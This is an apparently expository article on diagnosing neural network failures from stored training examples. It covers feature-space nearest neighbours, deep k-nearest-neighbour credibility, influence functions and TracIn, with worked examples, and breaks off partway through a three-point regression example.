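# Using stored examples to find why a neural network failed

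## Faults, features and stored examples

Example-based diagnosis is a family of techniques for finding out why a neural network gave a wrong or unwanted output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, and training adjusts those weights until the outputs on a collection of training examples come close to the desired ones. An engineer cannot look up the faulty line of code, because no line contains the rule for recognising a wolf, for example. The engineer can instead examine known examples, mostly from the training data, to find which ones the network treats as similar to the failed input, which ones produced the mistake, and which ones make a given internal part respond.

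*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides explanations of single outputs into those that score the importance of parts of the input and those that use examples. Developers want such explanations to help them improve a system, and accident investigators want them because they must recommend how to prevent similar accidents.

### A husky classified as a wolf

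In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" everywhere else. It did so regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose, and so mistook a husky on snow for a wolf.

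Suppose an engineer sees that one wrong answer and does not know how the training set was put together. An accuracy score is little help, because the classifier would score very well on test photographs with the same pattern (wolves on snow, huskies elsewhere). The engineer needs to know that the classifier relies on the background and that it learned this from the training photographs. The same wrong answer could have other causes, such as huskies labelled "wolf" in the training set or too few huskies with this kind of coat. The engineer has to tell these causes apart because correcting labels, for example, would not stop the classifier from relying on snow.

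### Failure and fault

Engineers who work on dependable computing have long distinguished a failure from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the wrong state inside the system that can lead to a failure. These definitions suit neural networks because anyone can observe a failure, but someone has to judge what caused it. A fault can also be dormant until certain conditions occur, just as the snow rule does no visible harm until a husky appears on snow.

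Where can a fault lie? Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, who call faults "bugs", sort them by source, and their scheme follows from the two formulas of ordinary supervised learning:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta), \qquad \hat y = f_{\hat\theta}(x_{\text{test}})$$

Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, on the training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The trained model $f$ then turns a new input into an output. A defect can be in the training data, the model, or the new input.

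Faults in the training data include wrong labels and spurious signals. A spurious signal is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Adebayo and colleagues created one by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these pictures scored 97 percent on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animal. In another run, they flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images. Test accuracy was 88 percent, compared with 94 percent for the same design trained on clean data. An engineer who saw only the 88 percent figure could easily attribute it to a hard task.

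One example of a fault in the model is a coding mistake that resets trained weights to their starting values. A fault in the input arises when the new data differ in kind from the training data, or when the software prepares images differently in training and in use.

The categories of fault overlap more than the formulas suggest. When a network fails on a husky on snow, an engineer can accurately place the fault in the training data, which lacked snowy huskies, or in the input, which was unlike anything in the training data. It is probably most practical to name the training data, because the engineer can add snowy huskies to it but can't prevent such inputs.

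### From an input to a feature vector

All of the techniques need some way to tell which examples are alike *to the network*, and most get it from the network's internal layers. Take the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Leaving aside some refinements, each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces negative results with zero:

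$$h = \max(0, Wx + b)$$

The result $h$ is the input to the next layer. The first five learned layers slide small filters across the picture. Each of the next two layers combines all its inputs into 4,096 numbers. The final layer turns the second set of 4,096 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes.

The list of numbers that one layer computes for an input is the input's feature vector at that layer. The properties that the network has learned to represent there are its features, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. If $z$ and $z'$ are the feature vectors of two inputs, the usual (Euclidean) distance between them is

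$$d(z, z') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i - z'_i)^2}$$

In a toy case, a network represents each picture by two features, snow and pointed ears. The misclassified husky has the vector (0.9, 0.8), a training wolf on snow has (0.9, 0.7), and a training husky on grass has (0.1, 0.8). The misclassified husky is 0.1 from the wolf and 0.8 from the other husky, so its nearest neighbour is the wolf. In real networks, single coordinates rarely have such clear meanings, so people look at the neighbouring pictures instead of the numbers.

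The distance between two inputs in the last hidden layer limits how much their class scores can differ. The final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$, so two inputs' scores for a class differ by at most the distance times the length of that class's weight vector. Inputs with the same $z$ get the same scores, however different their pixels are. But the distance counts all 4,096 coordinates equally and the final layer does not, so a training image can be close to the failed one because of properties that had little effect on the answer.

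Krizhevsky and his co-authors printed five test images beside the training images whose feature vectors were nearest. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the common reading of that figure, which is that the pixels differ considerably but the pictures have similar content. In *Training on test data* (2019), researchers used the same method to find near duplicates in a standard dataset of clothing pictures. They removed the last few layers from a trained network, computed feature vectors for the pictures, and ranked pairs of training and test images by distance, so a human analyst had to inspect only the closest pairs.

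The neighbours depend heavily on which layer supplies the vectors. *Mad Max* (2018), a mathematical study of deep networks, shows grids of neighbours for each layer, using a distance based on how many of the layer's units encode two images in the same way. In the early layers, a test image's neighbours share its colours and shapes more than its class. The husky classifier used an early layer, which may partly explain why a white background had so much influence.

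### Exemplars and prototypes

Psychologists argued about stored examples long before anyone applied them to neural networks. According to exemplar theory, a person decides that something is a bird by comparing it with remembered birds, including sparrows, ostriches and penguins. According to the rival prototype theory, the person compares it with a single abstract average of the category. An average takes less memory than many examples, but it works badly for unusual members such as penguins, which are easier to classify by comparison with remembered examples.

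Exemplars and prototypes are two kinds of evidence about a network. An exemplar is a stored real example, usually a training image, used to explain an output or a feature. A prototype is a point in feature space that represents many examples, such as the average feature vector of all training images of wolves. Usually no real image has exactly that vector, so people illustrate a prototype with the real image closest to it. Some networks learn prototypes during training and classify inputs by comparing them with these prototypes.

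This difference matters for finding faults. Suppose 2 of 100 training pictures labelled "wolf" really show huskies. They move the average wolf vector by only 2% of the gap between typical wolves and those two huskies, which nobody would notice. But a search for the stored examples nearest to a husky picture that the network got wrong may well put the two mislabelled pictures at the top.

### Retrieving cases to explain a network

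Case-based reasoning is a branch of computer science in which programs solve a new problem by finding a similar old one. It goes back to the work of Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s. A case-based system retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it does not fit, and retains the result for later. It can always show which past case it relied on. Neural networks cannot do this, and in the late 1990s two groups had the idea of supplying past cases for them.

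Keane and Kenny trace this history in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019). Shin and Park, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, set one input property at a time to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. They used these averages as weights in a nearest-neighbour search, so that properties with a large effect on the network counted for more in choosing the similar case. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the trained model itself to measure distance in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (1999). For a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, they compared a new patient's hidden-layer vector with those of all the training patients and retrieved the closest. Essentially the same search later became common for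 images.

The idea of explaining a neural network with stored examples spread slowly, and so did the evidence for it. Keane and Kenny narrowed 1,102 search results to 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems, in which retrieved cases explained a separate network. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped the people who saw them, and Caruana and colleagues reported no user trials.

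There is also a problem in principle, because an ordinary trained network does not use stored examples to produce its answer. It computes the answer from its weights, and an engineer finds the neighbours afterwards. In a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, the retrieved examples are the reason for the answer, because the classifier keeps its training examples and takes a vote among the closest ones.

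### The diagnostic procedure

The techniques differ mainly in how they choose examples, and they fit into one working procedure:

1. **Collect failures.** A single wrong answer may be a fluke. A set of huskies that all came out as wolves gives a pattern a chance to appear.
2. **Retrieve examples.** The engineer finds the training examples nearest to each failure in feature space, or those with the largest estimated influence (how much the output would change if training had left the example out or given it more weight).
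3. **Look for what they share.** The candidates include the background, a camera angle, a hospital tag on an X-ray or a suspicious label.
4. **State a suspected fault.** The statement should be one that could turn out false, for instance: "snow in the training photographs of wolves makes the classifier answer 'wolf', whatever the animal."
5. **Test it by an intervention.** The engineer changes the suspected cause, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the failure goes away.
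6. **Repair and re-measure.** The repair has to reduce failures on inputs that played no part in the diagnosis.

Retrieved training examples can suggest why a network failed, but only an intervention, such as retraining without them, can confirm the explanation. In a case that Keane and Kenny reproduce, a network classifies a handwritten "6" as "0", and the nearest training images are labelled "0" but look like sixes. They conclude that the network erred because the digit looks like those images. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and it doesn't establish what is wrong with the images. They may be real sixes that somebody mislabelled, which would call for new labels, or carelessly written zeros with correct labels, which would perhaps call for more training sixes of this shape. It is also possible that the images are similar to the "6" but had little to do with the mistake, in which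 case retraining without them would not correct it.

The husky experiment shows something similar about people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten test photographs with the classifier's answers. Twelve students named snow or the background as a possible cue, but the students also guessed at other patterns. After they saw what was in effect a heatmap for each picture, an image marking the regions to which a method attributes the output, 25 of the 27 named snow or the background. The experimenters knew this suspicion was right because they had deliberately built in the snow cue, but an engineer investigating a real failure has nobody who can confirm the cause.

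Some interventions reveal more about a failure than others. The engineer can replace the snow in the misclassified photograph with grass and keep the animal. If the answer changes to "husky", the background matters for this picture, though the edit does not show how the network came to depend on it. To test that, the engineer can change the suspected training examples, here by adding huskies on snow and wolves on grass, then train again and check whether the failure shrinks. Because any new training run shifts some outputs, a fair test needs a comparison run with an equal number of unrelated changes.

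Re-measuring after a repair can mislead when the test data contain the same giveaways as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup posts, where author names and header lines give the answer away. It scored 94.0 percent on the collection's own test messages and 57.3 percent on web pages gathered separately. A second version, trained after many of these giveaways were removed by hand, scored 88.6 percent on the test messages and 69.0 percent on the web pages. An engineer who checked the repair only against the original test messages would have concluded that it had made the classifier worse.

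## Retrieving the stored examples nearest to a failed input

The simplest way to choose examples is to search the training data for those closest to the failed input in feature space. The search needs no retraining, only access to the network's layers and to the data that trained it:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run every training example through the network once, and store its feature vector at that layer with its label.
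3. Compute the failed input's vector at the same layer.
4. Compare that vector with every stored one.
5. Return the *k* closest training examples with their labels and distances, where *k* is often a small number such as 10.

The comparison can use the Euclidean distance or the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(z, z') = \frac{\sum_i z_i z'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i {z'_i}^2}}$$

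The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and it does not change if every number in one of them doubles. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* partly because several operations inside a network rescale the vectors. Their method, EBE-DNN, also uses the most common label among the *k* neighbours as a separate prediction.

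Comparing raw pixels would be easier than comparing feature vectors but works badly, because the same object in two corners of the frame produces very different pixel values. Bilgin and Gunestas, in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021), used both methods to find the training images nearest to one photograph of a cat. The three nearest images were a deer and two birds when compared by pixels, and two cats and a deer when compared by feature vectors.

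Short vectors also make the search faster and take up less space. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) represented each image by the 2,048 numbers in a network's last hidden layer. Searching a million images took 4.81 seconds, and the vectors took up 7.63 gigabytes. With LPIPS, an earlier similarity measure that combines several layers into 484,992 numbers per image, the same search took 1,148 seconds and the vectors took up 1,807 gigabytes.

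### A worked example

Take an invented network with three features: snow, pointed ears and a collar. The husky that it mistook for a wolf has the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). Its cosine with a stored wolf at (0.8, 0.5, 0.0) is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.0}{0.990 \times 0.943} = 0.985$$

A stored husky at (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of only 0.394 to the failed picture, so the wolf is the nearest neighbour. To find which feature made the wolf so similar, the engineer can set the failed picture's features to zero one at a time, repeating the search after each change.

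| Change to the failed picture's vector | Cosine with the wolf | Cosine with the husky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.394 |
| Snow set to zero | 0.514 | 0.716 |
| Ears set to zero | 0.843 | 0.198 |
| Collar set to zero | 0.990 | 0.310 |

Only removing snow makes the husky the nearest neighbour, which suggests that snow contributed to the failure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because setting snow to zero in the failed picture alone imitates an edited photograph, which the search then compares with a wolf that still stands in snow. If the engineer ignores snow in all three pictures, the wolf is nearest again (0.970 against 0.720), because the collar barely shows in the failed picture but is prominent in the stored husky's. The snow and the hidden collar are therefore both possible causes. Neither calculation measures the effect on the network's output, so both still need to be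 tested on an edited photograph.

Coordinates in real networks seldom correspond to nameable things like "snow", but with text an engineer can remove parts of the input itself. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) removes one word at a time and measures how much the support among the neighbours falls. A common measure of support is the conformity score, which *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines as the percentage of nearest neighbours that belong to the predicted class. The usual method instead measures the fall in the network's confidence, which is a poor guide because networks are often far more confident than they are accurate.

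### Choosing the layer

Dong and colleagues repeated the search at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a standard image network. For a photograph of a blue car, the first layers again matched mainly colours, while the middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights in similar positions. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked quite unlike the photograph.

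The choice of layer affected the accuracy of the neighbours' vote much more than *k* did. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers gave the most accurate votes, sometimes more accurate than the network's own answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, layers 16 and 19 matched the network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from many classes. Dong and colleagues suggest that this layer's vectors generalise across classes. The drop may instead come from the structure of ResNet18. Most of its layers come in pairs, and the second layer of each pair computes only a correction that the network adds to a running total. By Dong and colleagues' numbering, layer 15 appears to be one of these second layers, while layers 16 and 19 work from the full total. If so, it would be better to take the vectors after the addition.

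Accuracy is also the wrong measure for diagnosis. If a layer's neighbours vote "husky" for a husky that the network called "wolf", the vote is correct but doesn't help explain the network's error. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) instead uses label agreement, the share of test inputs for which the nearest neighbour's label matches the network's answer. Computing this on failures alone would be better still, because two methods that are both right 99 percent of the time will agree on nearly every input.

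Another remedy is to weight the features by their effect on the answer, as Shin and Park did with input properties. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) multiplies each number in the vector by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and searches with the products. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, compute contributions to reduce double counting where features overlap. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, their contribution vectors raised the average share of neighbours belonging to one class (class purity) from 0.654 to 0.713. They call this evidence preliminary. Higher purity is not always better for an engineer, since a mixed list of neighbours can be a useful sign that the network confuses two classes.

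### What the neighbours suggest

If several of the ten training pictures returned for the failed husky clearly show huskies but are labelled "wolf", the engineer should suspect that those labels are wrong. The failed input's own label may also be wrong. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched two standard test sets for images whose neighbours strongly supported a label other than the official one. Some of the digits they found were ambiguous, but in the clear cases, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house-number 5 labelled as a 1, the answer counted as a failure was correct.

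If the ten pictures are correctly labelled and all show wolves in snow, the background is the suspected cause of the error. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) reports that for text, too, the neighbours of inputs that a language model misclassified can reveal spurious signals.

The search always returns *k* examples, however poor the match, so the distances matter as well as the pictures. An engineer can measure how far correctly classified inputs usually lie from their neighbours. If the failed husky lies much farther from its neighbours than almost all of those inputs do, the training data probably contain nothing like it, or the software prepared the image differently from the training images.

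All ten neighbours may also be correctly labelled huskies even though the network answers "wolf". The error then probably arises after the layer that supplied the vectors, so the engineer can repeat the search at later layers until wolves appear. If the last hidden layer still returns only huskies, the final layer is the likely source. None of these patterns proves that the neighbours caused the error.

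Bilgin and Gunestas get more out of the neighbours by feeding them back into the network. Each neighbour then falls into one of five cases, depending on its label and on the network's answer to it:

| Neighbour's class | Network's answer on the neighbour | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the failed input's | Right | The network fits this region well and the failure is an exception |
| Same as the failed input's | Wrong | The network may be badly fitted here |
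| Different | Right | The neighbour may have drawn the failed input towards its own class; if most neighbours are like this, the failed input is an outlier or near a boundary |
| Different | Wrong, but not the same mistake | No clue |
| Different | Wrong, with the same mistake | The network treats the failed input like its neighbours, and the input may be an outlier in its own class |

Bilgin and Gunestas trained a small network to tell three species of iris apart by four measurements of the flower. It misclassified two of 50 test flowers. One was a versicolor that the network called virginica. Of the 11 training flowers nearest to it, eight belonged to a different species from the test flower and were classified correctly. A plot of the petal measurements confirmed that the test flower lay on the border between versicolor and virginica. On CIFAR-10, they took the three nearest neighbours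 of each of 3,139 misclassified images. Almost half of these neighbours also had a different label from the misclassified image and were classified correctly.

The scheme is sensible for the irises but too coarse for ten classes. When the network called a frog a deer, the scheme counted nine of the frog's 11 neighbours. But it counts a neighbour even if it shows a correctly recognised bird, which doesn't explain the answer "deer". The scheme also assumes that the labels are correct. If a training husky is labelled "wolf" and the network has learned to repeat that label, the table lists the network's answer as correct and indicates a boundary problem, when the engineer should be correcting the label.

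### Measuring how well the training data support an answer

Papernot and McDaniel avoid choosing a single layer by searching at all of them. Their method, deep k-nearest neighbours, counts how many of the neighbours disagree with a candidate label. For an input $x$ and a label $j$, the nonconformity is

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of labels of the *k* nearest training examples at layer $\lambda$, and $l$ is the number of layers. To judge whether a count is high, they set aside some labelled examples that took no part in training and compute the same count for each of them with its true label. Call this collection of counts $A$. The support for label $j$ is the fraction of $A$ that is at least as high as the new count, and the credibility of the prediction is the support for the best label:

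$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{credibility}(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$$

Suppose a network has four layers and the search takes five neighbours at each, so the failed husky picture has 20 neighbours, 13 labelled "wolf" and seven labelled "husky". The nonconformity is 7 for "wolf" and 13 for "husky". If 12 of 100 set-aside pictures have a nonconformity of 7 or more and three have 13 or more, the support is 0.12 for "wolf" and 0.03 for "husky". Both labels have little support, but "wolf" has more, so the method predicts "wolf" with a credibility of 12 percent.

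In their experiments, using 75 neighbours per layer hardly changed accuracy, which was 99.1 percent on handwritten digits, against 99.2 percent for the network alone. Credibility was most useful on unfamiliar inputs. When they gave the digit network pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6 percent, while the network's own probability for its answer averaged 33 percent. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9 and 31 percent. For a house-number network, they were 15 and 52 percent on photographs of animals and vehicles, and 18 and 33 percent on rotated numbers.

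Low credibility therefore gives an engineer a reason to suspect a gap in the data. High credibility does not rule out a gap, because the formula uses the neighbours' labels but not their distances. An input far from everything in the training set would still have high credibility if its nearest neighbours all had the same label.

Searching every layer can also show where an error begins. Papernot and McDaniel tried this on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In early layers, the neighbours of these inputs often belonged to the true class, but in later layers they mostly belonged to the wrong one. Under one attack on the digit network, the network alone got 0.7 percent of the altered digits right, while classifying them by their neighbours' labels got 94.4 percent right. Under another attack, the neighbours' labels gave the right answer for only 16.8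 percent, so early layers do not always preserve it.

An engineer who can change the deployed system can also make it base its predictions on the neighbours. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model as usual, then replace its final layer with a simple classifier that works on the feature vectors, such as a nearest-neighbour vote or a decision tree. On two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the wrapped systems were mostly about as accurate as the originals. A wrapper's answer is based on the stored examples it uses, so those examples explain the answer if the engineer looks at all of them. If the vote used 75 examples and the screen shows five, most of those five may even have a different label from the one that won the vote.

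Su and colleagues stress that these examples explain the wrapper and not the original network, which can give a different answer to the same input. Comparing the two can still help diagnose a past failure of the original network. If a wrapper on the same feature vectors repeats the mistake, the network has probably placed the husky among the wolves before the final layer. If the wrapper classifies the husky correctly, the mistake more likely comes from the final layer.

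### Retrieving data for a repair

Retrieval can also supply training images to correct a network's failures. Singla and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and focused on 160 classes that were difficult for 20 accurate networks. They selected 1,031 photographs that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and held out another 719 failures for the final test. For each of the 1,031 photographs, they picked 46 close matches from about 950,000 Flickr photographs, which they had found by searching for the class names and had screened against the test images. They added these matches to the training set and trained again.

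The new network, trained with Flickr photographs chosen by similarity, classified 29.62 percent of the held-out failures correctly. The original network scored zero on this set because the set consisted of its own mistakes. A comparison network, trained with the same number of randomly chosen Flickr photographs of the same classes, scored 20.17 percent, so choosing by similarity added 9.45 percentage points. About two thirds of the improvement would have come anyway, from more pictures of the difficult classes and from random variation between training runs. Adding every Flickr photograph gave 23.09 percent on the held-out failures and cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test pictures of the 160 classes from 62.89 to 49.22 percent. Adding only the chosen photographs raised accuracy on those pictures to 64.62 percent.

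Retrieval works without anyone naming a fault first. This saves effort, but the engineer learns little about why the network failed, and the search can miss the cause. When Singla and colleagues tested retrieval on photographs with separate labels for the object and its setting, the neighbours shared the object far more often than the setting. A search starting from a husky on snow would tend to return huskies, many of them on grass. Results were worse without the class names. For a photograph of a king snake, the search returned similar scenes without a snake.

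Their best result used features from DINO, a family of image networks that learn without labels, rather than the failing network's own features. They conclude that DINO is significantly better at finding similar images, but the evidence for this is weak on the held-out failures. The best DINO version scored 29.62 percent there and ordinary ResNet-50 features scored 28.09 percent, a difference of about 11 photographs, while another DINO version scored only 26.98 percent. DINO's lead was clearer on the seed photographs and in keeping the setting.

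For a repair it doesn't matter whose features found the pictures, so long as the retrained network improves. For a diagnosis it matters a great deal. DINO's neighbours are the pictures that are alike to DINO, and they would stay exactly the same if someone scrambled the failing network's weights. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) uses a check of this kind to rule out measures of similarity that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. (In its tests overall, the best measure compared the changes that two examples would make to the network's weights, which is closer to estimating influence.)

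The second network is still useful for comparison. If DINO places the failed picture among huskies and the failing network places it among wolves on snow, the picture contains enough information to recognise the dog, but the failing network did not use it. The failure is then less likely to be due to an ambiguous photograph, and the engineer has two sets of pictures to compare.

### Which property of the example matters

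A serious objection to diagnosing faults from neighbours is that the viewer has to guess which property made an example a near match. A training photograph of a wolf shows snow, grey fur, a certain pose, pine trees and perhaps a photographer's watermark, and nothing in it marks which property put it at the top of the list. The viewer will probably pick something that a person would use to recognise a wolf, so a network that relies on the watermark would appear to be working properly.

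Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image network classified as "basketball". Earlier researchers had treated the mistake as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training pictures within the class "basketball" showed seven Black and three white players, which fits that explanation, but they also showed a ball of similar colour in the air, which could explain the mistake equally well. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the answer changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players, most noticeably on green backgrounds and in white clothes like Obama's. This is good evidence that the ball mattered, but it does not rule out bias because, as they acknowledge, skin colour could also have contributed.

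One reply to the objection is that several neighbours narrow down the possible explanations. If one wolf is in profile and the next faces the camera, pose is an unlikely explanation, but anything all ten share remains possible. A shared property is stronger evidence if it is rare in the class. If 40 percent of the training wolves stand in snow, ten wolves picked at random would all be in snow only about once in ten thousand times, so ten snowy neighbours would be striking. In the husky experiment, every training wolf stood in snow, so any ten wolves would have shared it. The engineer should therefore compare the neighbours with a random sample from the same class. If two properties always occur together in the training data, neighbours can't show which one mattered, and the engineer needs an edited or new photograph that separates them.

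Another approach is to mark the regions that match. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) divides the last convolutional layer into a grid, picks the cell of the test image that matters most to the answer, and searches a pool of nearest neighbours for the cell with the closest vector. The viewer sees a box around each of the two regions, for example a football and a basketball. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) marks regions in the training images that contributed to a mistake, though it ranks the images by estimated influence instead of nearness. When a network classified a sheep as a dog, the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian and a dog with a sheep, and the marked regions were on the dog in both.

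For a misclassified handwritten digit, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) chooses neighbours that are typical of the class the network predicted, so that a viewer can see how little the digit resembles them. This should make the error easier to notice. It is less suited to finding the cause, because it tends to leave out the odd training examples closest to the failure, such as a carelessly written or mislabelled digit.

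Marking regions only partly answers the objection, because it does not identify which property of a region mattered. A box around the ball does not show whether its colour, shape or position in the air led to "basketball". Recolouring the ball in the photograph would help to separate the effect of colour from that of shape. Some properties, such as a photograph's overall brightness, have no region to mark, and the marks are only as reliable as the method that draws them.

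## Estimating which training examples caused an error

A training example can closely resemble a failed input without contributing to the failure. The direct way to test whether an example contributed is to delete it, retrain the network and check whether the failure goes away, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Testing all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 training runs. Training data attribution methods score training examples by their estimated effect on a model's behaviour, and many of them need only one training run.

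### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the model would change if one training example counted very slightly more, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing that example.

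Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$ when the network's weights are $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ training examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, which shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $R$, which shows how fast the slopes of $R$ themselves change. The derivation has five steps:

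1. Give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. Call the new best weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$.
2. At a minimum all slopes are zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Close to the old minimum, the slopes of $R$ grow in proportion to the distance moved, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) \approx H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. For small $\epsilon$, this gives $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
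4. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, which shifts the weights by about $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
5. Multiply this shift by the slopes of the loss on the test input:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive result means that the test loss would rise without the example, so the example helps, while a negative result means that it does harm. If the engineer computes the loss on the misclassified husky using its correct label, the training examples with the most negative results are the suspected causes of the error.

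Koh and Liang compare the influence formula with a nearest-neighbour search, using a simple classifier (a logistic regression) that tells the handwritten digit 1 from 7. The formula gives more influence to training examples that the classifier fits badly. The inverse Hessian also gives an example more influence if it moves the weights in a direction that does little to increase the loss on other training examples. For a test image of a 7, many of the harmful training images were also 7s. Without the Hessian, the formula rated every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

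The full Hessian is impractical to compute for large networks. ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million weights, so its Hessian would have some 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead compute products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They repeat such products to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ once for each failed input. After that, each training example needs only its own gradient and one dot product.

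The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a step called damping, so that the inverse still exists.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Each training step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a few examples. Ideally, the paper's method, TracIn, would add up how much the test loss fell each time training used a given example. If every step used a single example, the totals for all the examples would sum to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

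This ideal version is impractical. The engineer would need to know the failed input before training began, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that training on one example at a time is far too slow. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use an approximation. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$. They compute this product only at saved copies of the weights, known as checkpoints:

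$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage. Examples with a positive score reduced the test loss, and examples with a negative score increased it.

On a small digit network, the gradient approximation of each training step's effect on the loss correlated at 0.978 with the real change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that relying on a few checkpoints reduces accuracy further. The choice of checkpoints also affects which faults the method finds. When Pruthi and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10, they found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with a later one. Checkpoints from the end of training add little because the gradients are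 tiny by then.

TracIn also treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out retraining. If the training set contains two copies of a mislabelled husky image, deleting one may change nothing, because the network still trains on the other. Leave-one-out retraining would then find that neither copy caused the error, while TracIn would attribute part of the error to each.

### A worked example with three points

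The smallest useful case is a model with one weight, $y = \theta x$, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, −3). The last point should have been (3, 3), but somebody entered the wrong sign. With loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, the best weight is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times (-3)}{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{-4}{14} = -0.286$$

For a test input of 2 with the correct answer 2, the model predicts −0.571, and the test loss is 3.31.

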